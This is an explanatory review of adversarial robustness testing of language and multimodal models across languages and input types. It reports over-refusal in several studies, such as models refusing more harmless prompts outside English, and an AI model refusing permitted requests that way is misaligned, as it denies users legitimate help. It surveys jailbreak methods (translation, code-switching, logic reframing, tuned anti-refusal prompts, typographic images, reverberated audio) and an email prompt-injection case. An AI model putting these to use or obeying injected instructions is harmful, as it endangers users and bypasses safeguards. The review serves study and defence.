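# Adversarial robustness testing of AI models across text, image, voice and document inputs in many languages

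## What is tested and how a test is run

Adversarial robustness testing means sending an AI model inputs designed to make it fail and counting how often it does. The models tested are large language models, which reply to text with text, and multimodal models, which also take in images, speech or documents. These forms of input are called input types, or modalities. People use these models in dozens of languages, but developers have done most of their safety training and testing in English text. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, found that existing safety benchmarks for models that read images centred exclusively on English. A good score on such a benchmark does not show how the same model behaves when the same request arrives in Hausa, in a photographed note or in a voice message.

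### How an input reaches the model

A language model computes on numbers, so every input must first be converted into them. For text, a program called a tokenizer splits the input into tokens (a word, part of a word, sometimes a single character) and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. Each token corresponds to a vector, a list of numbers that the model can process. In the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2026) describes a recent model whose vocabulary has 250,000 entries, up from 150,000, and credits the new tokenizer with efficiency gains of 10 to 60% across most languages. The tokenizer works from bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so it can represent any script, but text in a language that was rare in the data used to build the vocabulary tends to break into more and shorter pieces.

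Images and sound each pass through an encoder, a separate neural network that turns them into vectors of the same kind as those used for text. In Qwen3.5-Omni, software first converts a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The speech encoder then condenses every 16 columns into one vector, which covers about 160 milliseconds of speech, roughly a syllable. A vision encoder turns images into vectors. The vectors from all the inputs go into one sequence, which the language model processes as a whole. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a similar layout for NVIDIA's model, with one encoder for vision and another for audio added to a language model.

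*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes how a multimodal model processes its inputs in three steps. Each input Xᵢ goes through its own encoder to give Zᵢ = Eᵢ(Xᵢ), a fusion step combines the Zᵢ into one joint representation, and a decoder produces the output. Developers often train the encoders separately, on images alone or sound alone, and any weakness from that training carries over into the combined model. An encoder's language coverage can also differ from the language model's. Chinese and English each made up 35% of the training data for Qwen3.5-Omni's speech encoder, and all other languages together made up the remaining 30%.

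Speech can also reach a model as text. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, describes a chained pipeline in which one program transcribes the speech, a text model writes a reply and another program reads it aloud. The text model never receives the sound, so an accent or a noisy line affects the reply only if it changes the transcript. The guide also describes products in which a single model interprets the audio directly, and others in which a voice model handles the conversation while a separate model does the reasoning. Two studies of "voice input" may therefore have tested different kinds of system.

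Documents vary even more, because how they reach the model depends on the file format. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, current models receive a PDF as both extracted text and an image of each page, but receive only the text of a Word or PowerPoint file, without embedded pictures. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes the same treatment of PDFs. Google's Gemini models read PDF pages as images and, since Gemini 3, also receive the text embedded in the file. According to Google's *Document understanding*, the models receive other formats as plain text, without charts or formatting. A sentence inside a picture can therefore reach the model from a PDF but not from the same document saved in Word format, so a test result for "documents" is incomplete without the file format.

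### Where the safeguards sit

After a model has learned from a large body of data, developers give it safety training, which teaches it to decline dangerous requests. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A guard model is a separate model that checks for harm in inputs, outputs or the actions of an agent, which is a model that can use tools, for instance to send email. The company running a product can place a guard model before the main model, after it or both, and can replace the guard model without retraining anything else.

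The input type affects what a guard model can check. OpenAI notes that in a chained voice pipeline, a developer can run policy checks on the transcript before the text model responds. When one model processes audio directly, a text-only guard model needs a transcript before it can check anything.

An attack may fail because the main model recognises it or because a detector outside the model does. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises testers in *AI security testing* to send attacks through the whole production system, filters included. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), drawing on their work at Microsoft, similarly found in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that attacks aimed only at a model may not carry over to the finished product, and that testers who ignore components such as input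 filters will probably miss weaknesses there. ("Red teaming" means playing the attacker.) Testing the model alone is still the better way to learn what its safety training achieved, since no filter affects the result.

### Three aims of an attack

Some attacks only try to make the model wrong. The user asks an innocent question, such as what a picture shows, and the attacker has altered the picture so that the answer is false. The usual instrument is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image or sound, computed to make a model fail. For an image x with correct answer y, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

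maximise J(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel changing by more than ε

Here f is the model, J measures how far its output is from y, and ε is a limit small enough that a person would hardly notice the difference. Jain and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers computed such images using vision encoders they had full access to, and Google's chatbot Bard then misdescribed the images as well.

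A jailbreak is an input designed to get a model to give help that its safety training should prevent. The attacker is usually the user. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an image-reading model that usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when they overlaid the same kind of instruction on a picture. An image that contains a request as written words is called a typographic image. The attacker doesn't need to compute a perturbation to make one, but the model must be able to read the words.

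In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the model processes, such as a document or web page, so that the model follows them instead of the user's instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends the user an email containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant puts a malicious link in its summary. The user is the victim and has asked for nothing improper. The attack works because language models often fail to distinguish instructions they should follow from material they should only read.

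The aims can overlap, since a perturbed image may also serve as a jailbreak. Jain and colleagues sorted 65 studies by main aim and counted 20 on errors, 21 on jailbreaks and related safety failures, and 14 on controlling the model's instructions. Most of the rest concerned tampering with training data, which happens before a model receives user input. Of the 65 studies, 58 involved images or video and only nine involved audio.

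### What the tester can see

White-box testing means testing with access to a model's internal parameters. The tester can then calculate how each pixel or sound sample influences the output and adjust the input accordingly, which is how most adversarial perturbations come about. Black-box testing uses only the model's inputs and outputs. (Jain and colleagues also recognise a gray-box setting, in which the tester knows part of the system, for instance its vision encoder.)

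Most commercial systems do not give outsiders the access that white-box methods need. Malik and colleagues, for example, computed their adversarial images only on PALO and PARROT, two open models. A black-box tester can still compute such an image on an open model and try it on a closed one, or vary the wording and presentation of a request and observe the responses. White-box results help estimate the worst case but are less useful for predicting what ordinary attackers will do. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple manual techniques often worked as well as computed ones, and sometimes better.

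### What counts as a low-resource language

A low-resource language has little digital text or speech available for training, however many people speak it. In an interview published by Stanford (2025), the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo gave Swahili as an example: it has 200 million speakers but too little digitised material for AI models to learn from, while Welsh has far fewer speakers but more material. Quechua, which millions of people speak in South America, is also low-resource, as are the three major Nigerian languages, Hausa, Yorùbá and Igbo. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey covering those three, classes over 90% of the world's 7,170 languages as low-resource.

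Researchers do not agree on which languages count as low-resource. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that use the term and found that the most common criterion was a shortage of data, though some papers used the number of speakers, the supply of trained experts or the lack of basic software. The label covers languages in very different situations, so a finding about Zulu may not hold for Quechua.

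### One request, from seed to score

Suppose a developer has forbidden its model to help anyone open a blue box. This made-up rule lets us follow a whole test without including anything dangerous. The tester starts with a seed prompt in English: "Tell me how to open the blue box." A real test would take its seed prompts, often fifty or more, from a published collection of harmful requests.

The next step is translation, in this example into Hausa. Malik and colleagues, who adapted English benchmarks into 11 other languages, had several language models translate each item. A model then translated each candidate back into English (back-translation), and another check compared the result with the original. A candidate would preserve the meaning well enough if "blue box" came back as "blue chest", but would be useless if "open" came back as "close". Because back-translation can miss errors, native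 or proficient speakers then chose among the best candidates.

The tester then renders the Hausa sentence in the chosen input type:

- **Text:** the sentence goes in as it stands.
- **Image:** software draws the sentence as a typographic image, and a harmless typed message directs the model to it. Malik and colleagues inspected such images by eye for broken or missing characters and for the direction of the script, which matters for Arabic and Urdu.
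- **Speech:** a person or a synthetic voice reads the sentence aloud. OpenAI's guide recommends starting with synthetic speech, which is easy to repeat exactly, and moving on to human recordings.
- **Document:** the tester puts the sentence in a file and uploads it by the route a real user would take.

In a prompt-injection test, the user instead makes an innocent request, such as asking for a summary of the file, and the sentence about the box is placed inside the file as an instruction. For products that search a collection of documents, OWASP advises testers to load the planted document through the real pipeline and confirm that the system retrieves it. Otherwise, a failed attack might mean only that the model never received the instruction.

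The tester then sends the input and records the model's version and settings. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence, and testers often send each request several times.

A judge then labels each response. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for stock phrases of refusal, or an LLM judge, which is a language model used to label another model's responses as safe or unsafe. All three make mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formalize the procedure in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A transformation τ turns the seed P into the adversarial input τ(P), the target system L returns a response R = L(τ(P)), and the judge J gives R a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. The judge assesses R against the original seed, so a fluent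 answer about a red box should get a 0.

An attempt can end in three ways. The model may give unsafe help, here by explaining how to open the blue box. It may understand the request and refuse. Or it may give a response that is harmless only because it could not read or did not understand the request, which is called comprehension failure. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found many comprehension failures when they translated fifty harmful requests into low-resource languages and sent them to Vicuna, a small open model. In 31 of the 50 final responses they reviewed, Vicuna had just translated the request back into English.

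The attack success rate follows from the labels:

attack success rate = unsafe responses ÷ attempts

Some researchers count requests instead, and call a request broken if any of several attempts succeeds. This can greatly change the reported success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p is 1%, ninety attempts produce at least one success about 60% of the time, although each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

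The refusal rate is the share of inputs that the model understands and declines, and it needs reporting next to the attack success rate. Take some invented figures for 200 attempts in each language:

| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help | 30 | 30 |
| Refusal | 170 | 110 |
| Comprehension failure | 0 | 60 |
| Attack success rate | 15% | 15% |
| Unsafe share of the requests understood | 15% | 21% |

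The model is equally safe in both languages if judged only by attack success rate. But when it understood the request, it gave unsafe help more often in Hausa, so a later version with better Hausa might well score worse. Malik and colleagues found a real case of this pattern, which they call safety-by-failure, in PALO. It gave unsafe answers to 4% of harmful text requests in Urdu and 6% in Bengali, far below its rate in English, but it refused few of the requests in Urdu or Bengali.

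Each of these rates describes one test cell, a single combination of language, input type and attack method. The Hausa column above, for example, might cover only plain typed requests. To test the same requests as speech, the tester has to record them, send them and label the new responses.

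## Experiments with translated text

The simplest way to test a model outside English is to translate a written request and send it as plain text. Because the input is still text and the attacker uses no other technique, any difference from the English result should come from the language or the translation. Researchers have run this experiment many times since 2023. Some found that translation defeats a model's safety training on most requests, while others found that it has almost no effect.

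### The first results

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, took the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public collection, and had Google Translate put each of them into twelve languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and labelled them by hand. A reply was a bypass if GPT-4 engaged with the request and a rejection if it declined. Replies that were nonsense, or neither harmful nor a refusal, went down as unclear. Seven of the thirteen sets of results, counting English, looked like this:

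| Language | Bypass | Rejection | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

Yong and colleagues' headline figure of 79% counts a request as successful if it got past GPT-4 in any of four low-resource languages (the last four in the table). The highest rate for a single language was 53%. Four languages that succeeded independently at the rates shown would together reach 84%, so the rise from 53% to 79% is about what one would expect from giving the attacker four tries. Counted the same way, the rate was 22% for four mid-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones, so GPT-4 was still far more vulnerable in low-resource languages.

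In most of the unclear replies, GPT-4 had misunderstood the request. It often just named the language or translated the request into English, and in one case it took a "script" for hacking to be the script of a play. If we exclude the unclear replies, GPT-4 complied with 86% of the remaining Hmong requests and 76% of the Zulu ones, even though Hmong looks about half as dangerous as Zulu in the table. Yong and colleagues did not determine how many of the unclear replies came from bad translation and how many from GPT-4's weak grasp of the language.

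*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The paper tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 in an "unintentional" scenario, in which a user asks in their own language, and an "intentional" one, in which an attacker adds a jailbreak. XSafety, a dataset from the same year, also covers ten languages and sorts its prompts into 14 kinds of safety problem. All four models first tested with it, including ChatGPT, gave unsafe answers more often in other languages than in English. The datasets remain useful, but developers have since replaced all these models, so the 2023 rates are mainly of historical interest.

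### Ten models in 79 languages

The widest test of plain translation so far is by Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, who put ten widely deployed models through English and 78 low-resource languages. A raw attack success rate would mix two problems here, because some models already answer harmful requests in English and need no translation to do so. Migone therefore used a conditional measure:

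bypass rate = requests answered safely in English but unsafely in translation ÷ requests answered safely in English

In other words, it is the chance of an unsafe answer in some language, given a safe answer to the same request in English. Suppose that two invented models receive the same 100 harmful requests in English and then in one other language:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered safely in English | 90 | 60 |
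| Of those, unsafe in translation | 27 | 15 |
| **Bypass rate** | **30%** | **25%** |
| Unsafe in translation, out of all 100 | 35% | 47% |
| Bypass rate on the 60 requests that both answered safely in English | 20% | 25% |

Model B gives more unsafe answers in the second language, but it gave many of them in English too. The bypass rate excludes those and counts only the failures that appear after translation. However, translation doesn't cause all of these failures, because some requests that a model refused once in English would succeed on a second try. Repeating the test in English would therefore also give a bypass rate above zero.

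Migone found mean bypass rates from 21.9% to 44.4%, where the bypass rate is the share of requests answered safely in English that received an unsafe answer after translation.

The risk was concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same for all ten models. The study's title and scope match those of a report that Welo Data (2025), which sells multilingual training data, announced in November 2025, and the two probably describe the same experiment at different stages. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes the design in more detail. The team drew harmful, controversial and safe prompts from five public collections, including MultiJail and AdvBench, translated them with commercial software and had people check a sample. An automatic grader then labelled 210,000 responses, which works out at about 266 prompts per model and language.

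In that analysis, the odds of an unsafe answer were 60 to 90% higher in Niger-Congo languages (such as Yoruba, Igbo, Zulu and Swahili) and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. If 20% of answers in the Indo-European group were unsafe, for example, those odds would mean 29 to 32% in the other group. Word order, the only grammatical feature the team tested, made no meaningful difference.

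Bad translation complicates the comparison between families. Machine translation into languages with little data can degenerate, for instance by repeating a phrase or dropping the key part of a sentence. Migone found that the ordering of the families was confounded with this degeneration, so we can't tell how much of a family's high rate comes from gaps in safety training and how much from damaged requests. The differences between models are better supported, because all ten received the same translations and the variation in the ordering from model to model stayed significant under every control that Migone applied.

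Newer translators reduce the problem but have not removed it. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used recent OpenAI models to translate 296 harmful requests, then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to check strictly whether each translation fully preserved the meaning and the harmful intent. The check passed 96.6% of the translations into Haitian Creole, 91.2% into Swahili and 88.5% into Lao, but only 74.0% into Igbo. A tester who skipped this check would have sent a weakened or altered request about a quarter of the time in Igbo, and might then have counted a harmless answer to a harmless question as either a failure or a success of safety training.

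Migone's last finding is that model rankings depend on how the condition "safe in English" is applied. Migone compared three reasonable ways to apply it, all of which estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank between them, although the underlying responses were the same. The bottom row of the invented table shows how this can happen. Model A looks worse when we judge each model on its own set of safe English answers, because A's set includes thirty harder requests that B had already failed in English. On the sixty requests they share, A looks better. A company looking for the safest of the ten models could easily have chosen a different one depending on which ranking it used.

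### Mixed languages and partly translated requests

People who speak several languages often mix them in one sentence, which linguists call code-switching. An attacker can do the same on purpose. *Multilingual Blending* (2024) compared malicious questions in a single language with questions that mixed two to six languages, using two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In single high-resource languages, fewer than 3% of the questions got past either model. The highest rates for any single language were 16% on GPT-3.5, in Irish, and 6% on GPT-4o, in Greek and Filipino. Mixtures of high-resource languages reached 42% on GPT-3.5 and 13% on GPT-4o, and mixtures that included lower-resource languages reached 66% and 34%.

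The rate for high-resource mixtures is more informative. Both models handled each of those languages well on its own, so a shortage of training data in any single language cannot explain the failures. Mixing helped only up to a point, because GPT-3.5 sometimes tried to translate questions with more than five languages back into English instead of answering them.

Mixing languages also works differently from ordinary translation as the languages get rarer. *Minionese*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covers 18 languages and compares standard translation with code-switching (mixing languages), transliteration (writing a language in another script) and "translationese" (wording that keeps traces of the original language). Each method exposed a different pattern of weaknesses. Code-switching stayed effective even in the languages with the least data, while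 the effect of transliteration depended on the script.

None of this shows which part of a mixed request matters. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, split each harmful request into what the user asks for ("tell me") and the harmful action itself ("open the blue box", in the example from the previous section). They then translated only one of the two, keeping the rest in English:

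- **Request part in Spanish:** "Dime how to open the blue box."
- **Action part in Spanish:** "Tell me how to abrir la caja azul."

Both sentences contain the same two languages and ask for the same thing. Zhou and colleagues built nine versions of each request, one for every combination of English, Chinese and Spanish in the two parts. They kept the 190 requests for which all nine versions passed an automatic check of meaning. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the refusal rate was 5.3 percentage points lower when the action was in the foreign language than when the request part was, for both Spanish and Chinese. DeepSeek's chat model showed the same gap for Spanish and none for Chinese. None of these gaps was statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons, so each could be due to chance.

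Zhou and colleagues later added two models, whose results were further apart. Mistral Small 4 had a gap of 13.7 points for Spanish, which remained significant after correction. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of requests in every version, so there was little room for a gap. As expected, unsafe answers were more common where refusals were less common. Gemini gave unsafe help on 9.6% of the requests with a Spanish action and 3.7% of those with a Spanish request part.

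Models may recognise danger by words such as "blue box" and miss them in another language, but the experiment can't quite show this because translating the action part also puts more foreign text into the sentence than translating the request part. In the Chinese translations, the action part averages 14 characters and the request part 5. Comprehension failure seems a less likely explanation. Zhou and colleagues separately asked Gemini to recover both parts of each sentence. Among the requests it recovered correctly, the gap was still 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese.

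### English jailbreaks and defences in other languages

The requests so far have been plain, but most jailbreak methods add something to the request, and their inventors usually develop and test them in English. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tried two such methods on six models in ten languages. One rewrites the request as a formula in formal logic and presents it as an exercise. The other surrounds the request with rules against refusing and a string of text tuned by computer. For all six models, they used a version tuned on GPT-4o. The requests came from AdvBench and from the 200 standard requests in HarmBench, a newer and more varied collection.

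The attack success rates on HarmBench show how much the answer depends on the model:

| Model and method | English | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain request | 4.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o, logic | 61.0% | 54.0% | 63.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o, tuned prompt | 15.0% | 5.0% | 82.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, plain request | 6.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, logic | 6.0% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 29.5% |
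| Claude Sonnet 4, tuned prompt | 0.0% | 44.0% | 13.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain request | 6.0% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, logic | 74.0% | 63.0% | 30.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned prompt | 94.5% | 90.5% | 72.5% | 81.0% |

The results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 are the strongest evidence against testing only in English. Translation alone hardly affected the model, and the tuned jailbreak prompt failed completely in English, but combining the two worked on almost half of the requests in Turkish and Swahili. A tester who tried plain requests in Swahili and the jailbreak in English would have declared the model safe and missed its vulnerability to the combination.

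Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, shows the reverse. It was far safer in English than in Bengali for plain requests, but less safe in English under either jailbreak. Weaker comprehension of Bengali may be part of the reason, since a model has to understand the logic puzzle before it can give a harmful answer to it. Atil and colleagues reported only unsafe responses and did not separate invalid ones from refusals, so their figures cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

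Native speakers checked the automatic labels, each reading a sample of a hundred responses per language. Agreement was reasonable in the nine languages checked, but no Swahili speaker was found, so the Swahili figures come from the LLM judge alone.

As defences, Atil and colleagues tried a prompt that makes a model check its own output and a small, separately trained classifier that blocks harmful responses. Both could work outside English, but how well depended on the language and the model, so a developer can't validate such a defence once in English and then rely on it in other languages.

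### Safety training in many languages

The obvious remedy is to do safety training in more languages. The MultiJail team tried this in 2023. They had a language model write safe and unsafe examples and translate them, used the results as training data, and tracked whether the trained model remained useful for other tasks. Some safety training also carries over between languages by itself. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model to refuse in English alone did not make it safe in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm, but that safety carried over better between closely related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish.

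Training data is the main obstacle. Native speakers who can write harmful requests are expensive to recruit, and a well-trained language model often refuses to translate such requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, got round this with templates. In the blue box example, their method would work as follows:

1. A language model removes the words that make the request harmful and leaves a labelled gap: "Tell me how to open the [container]."
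2. It translates the now harmless template, and another model checks the translation.
3. It fills the gap in the target language with "blue box", which makes a harmful request, or with a permitted object such as a red box, which makes a harmless twin.
4. Where possible, it also makes a local version, using a group, place or event that people in that culture would recognise.

The harmless twins test for over-refusal, which means refusing requests that a model should answer. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two models. In one of them, refusals of unsafe prompts stayed largely stable across languages, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 6% in English to between 13% and 24% in the other languages. Measuring only attack success would have missed this increase.

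Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 2,000 English requests into training data in 44 languages and kept another 500 for testing. They also turned HarmBench's 200 standard requests into a separate test in 60 languages, so at least 16 of the test languages had no training data. They then trained four small open models in two stages. In the first, each model learned from examples of refusals and of helpful answers. In the second, it learned from pairs of its own responses, one better than the other. Averaged over the languages of the HarmBench test, the results for models that had already had ordinary safety training were:

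| Model | Attack success, before and after | Over-refusal, before and after | School maths score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

Attack success fell in all four models, and by almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included. That is encouraging for the thousands of languages that no one is likely to cover one by one. But Olmo began refusing a fifth of the harmless twins, and all four models got worse at school mathematics, Llama by more than 15 points. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the first stage of training was too aggressive and that the general examples mixed into it were not good enough.

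The table may also overstate how well the method works. The training and test requests started from different English collections, but the same pipeline produced both, so the trained models had seen thousands of requests built like the ones in the test. On PolyTox, an outside benchmark for toxic text, unsafe output fell slightly for Olmo and the newer Apertus model but rose for the other two (from 4.4% to 6.1% for Llama). The over-refusal figures are uncertain as well. Human raters agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels they checked but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of the refusals counted as mistakes were probably reasonable.

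The local versions were more useful for widening test coverage than for strengthening attacks. They lowered attack success in most of the larger open models that Neuwinger and colleagues tested. But when only the filled-in words differed, local and generic versions broke models about equally often, and fewer than half of the requests that succeeded in either version succeeded in both. Testing only translated English examples would have missed many of these failures.

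### Why results for plain translation disagree

Several recent studies found that plain translation had little or no effect. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, sent requests translated into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu to ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. Single messages were ineffective, but conversations over several turns worked better. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives safety scores for 14 models on a set of 670 English prompts and on a second set with 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both sets. The other twelve scored an average of 0.03 lower on the multilingual set, on a scale from 0 to 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell most, from 0.65 to 0.53. Because English makes up a quarter of the multilingual set, Gemini's average in the other three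 languages must have been about 0.49. These results are hard to reconcile with bypass rates of 22 to 44%.

Differences between models explain part of the disagreement. AdvBench allows a rough comparison over time, since both Yong and colleagues and Atil and colleagues used all 520 of its requests. In Bengali, attack success fell from 13.3% on GPT-4 in 2023 to 0.8% on GPT-4o in 2025, and in Arabic it fell from 3.7% to 0.2%. Small open models had improved much less, and Llama 3.1 8B still gave unsafe answers to 52% of the same requests in Bengali. Translation can also make attacks less successful. Among the larger open models that Neuwinger and colleagues tested, it raised attack success on HarmBench from 0% to 13.7% for Olmo 3.1 32B but lowered it from 13.0% to 5.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) likewise found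 22 of 61 model configurations more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

But the model can't be the whole explanation, because researchers also disagree about the same one. Llama 3.1 8B appears in several of these studies, three of which report a figure for Bengali:

| Study | Requests | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atil and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench | 6.0% unsafe | 54.0% unsafe |
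| Atil and colleagues | 520 from AdvBench | 1.7% unsafe | 51.9% unsafe |
| *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* | 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest | 2.5% not refused | 19.4% not refused |
| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) | 75 harmful prompts | 0.0% unsafe | 10.7% unsafe |

In all three, the model is less safe in Bengali than in English, but the size of the difference varies by a factor of five. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* attributes its low figure, compared with the 79% from 2023, to two more years of multilingual safety training. That is hard to accept as the main reason, because the first two rows concern the same model. The 79% also combines results from four languages, so it should not be compared with a rate for one. Chance does not explain the gap either, because with 8 unsafe responses out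 of 75, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20%, but not 50%.

That leaves the prompts, the translations and the judges. Prompts clearly matter. In Bengali tests by Atil and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of AdvBench requests and 15.5% of HarmBench requests. AdvBench has been public since 2023, so developers may well have trained their models on it. The Welo Data prompts included controversial questions and requests for medical advice, where a judge can call an answer unsafe even if the user didn't ask for help with a crime. If Migone used the same prompts, they would raise the bypass rates.

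The choice of judge can change the results just as much. In a pilot by Zhou and colleagues, two LLM judges labelled 6.4% and 17.4% of the same Gemini responses unsafe, although they nearly always agreed on which responses were refusals. For Llama 3.1 8B, Atil and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the responses in the original language, while *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* used Llama-Guard-3-1B, a much smaller guard model that may miss harm in languages it handles poorly.

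Reported results vary most for Yoruba. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of 572 harmful requests in Yoruba. The responses were translated back into English and labelled by the guard model WildGuard. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, the same model gave unsafe responses to between five and eight of 75 Yoruba requests. No Yoruba speaker had checked those labels.

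## Experiments with speech, accents and altered sound

A spoken test starts from the same translated requests as a written one, but the tester must convert them to audio, and the voice, accent and recording conditions can change the result. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr ran one of the first such tests in several languages in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025). They reported very large effects, which later work has only partly confirmed.

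### How a spoken test is made

Roh and colleagues used commercial software to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench from English into five other languages, then had a text-to-speech program read out all six versions. They also made two kinds of accented English. For "natural" accents they used voices trained on the English of six countries, including Kenya and Singapore. For "synthetic" accents they gave English text to voices trained on another language, such as Japanese or Arabic. A computer generated both kinds of voice, so the names are misleading.

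The last step alters the sound. An echo adds one quieter, delayed copy of the speech:

y(t) = x(t) + α · x(t − d)

Here x(t) is the original sound at time t, d is the delay, and α, a number below 1, sets how loud the copy is.

Reverberation is the blur that a room adds, because sound reaches the listener by thousands of different paths. To reproduce it, an engineer records how the room responds to a single sharp click. This recording is the impulse response, h. Software then treats every sample of the speech as a small click of its own and adds up the responses:

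y(t) = Σ x(τ) · h(t − τ), summed over all times τ up to t

The simplest case is an echo, in which h contains just two clicks. Roh and colleagues used three impulse responses, from a room, a railway setting and a guitar. They also imitated whispering by lowering the volume, muffling the high frequencies and adding a faint hiss. With five altered versions of every clean recording, they had 102,720 audio files. Unlike most adversarial perturbations, these changes don't require white-box access.

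### Speech against text

The five models in the test were all open: Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, MERaLiON, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Ultravox. Roh and colleagues chose them because they had refused nearly all harmful spoken requests in an earlier benchmark. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, labelled the responses. Averaged over the five models, the attack success rates were:

| Language | Text | Clean speech | Speech with guitar reverberation |
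|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.38% | 2.02% | 17.62% |
| Spanish | 3.15% | 5.44% | 32.60% |
| French | 3.53% | 4.79% | 31.48% |
| Portuguese | 6.13% | 6.29% | 38.04% |
| Italian | 4.07% | 6.54% | 40.52% |
| German | 3.92% | 12.31% | 41.58% |
| Average | 3.86% | 6.23% | 33.64% |

The paper's abstract gives the success rate of multilingual audio attacks as 3.1 times that of text attacks, but that ratio is for German alone. The average for all six languages is 1.6 times, or 1.3 times without German, and attacks in English succeeded slightly less often as speech than as text. So for clean speech, the study shows a modest weakness in languages other than English and a large, unexplained one in German.

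Reverberation had a far bigger effect. The guitar version raised attack success rates by an average of 27.41 percentage points. In the worst case, the success rate against Qwen2-Audio in German rose from 9.71% to 57.79%.

### Does altered sound hide the request or garble it?

There are two possible explanations for such a rise. The distortion may hide the dangerous words from the model's safeguards but leave enough for the model to work out what the user wants. The model then explains how to open the blue box, and the jailbreak has succeeded. Alternatively, the distortion may garble the request so badly that the model produces confused text, which Llama Guard 3 labels unsafe because it contains alarming words, even though the jailbreak has failed.

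Roh and colleagues measured how much of the speech survived. They ran the altered recordings through Whisper-large-v3, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, and calculated the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

All five models use some version of Whisper to process sound, so its errors are a reasonable guide to what they heard.

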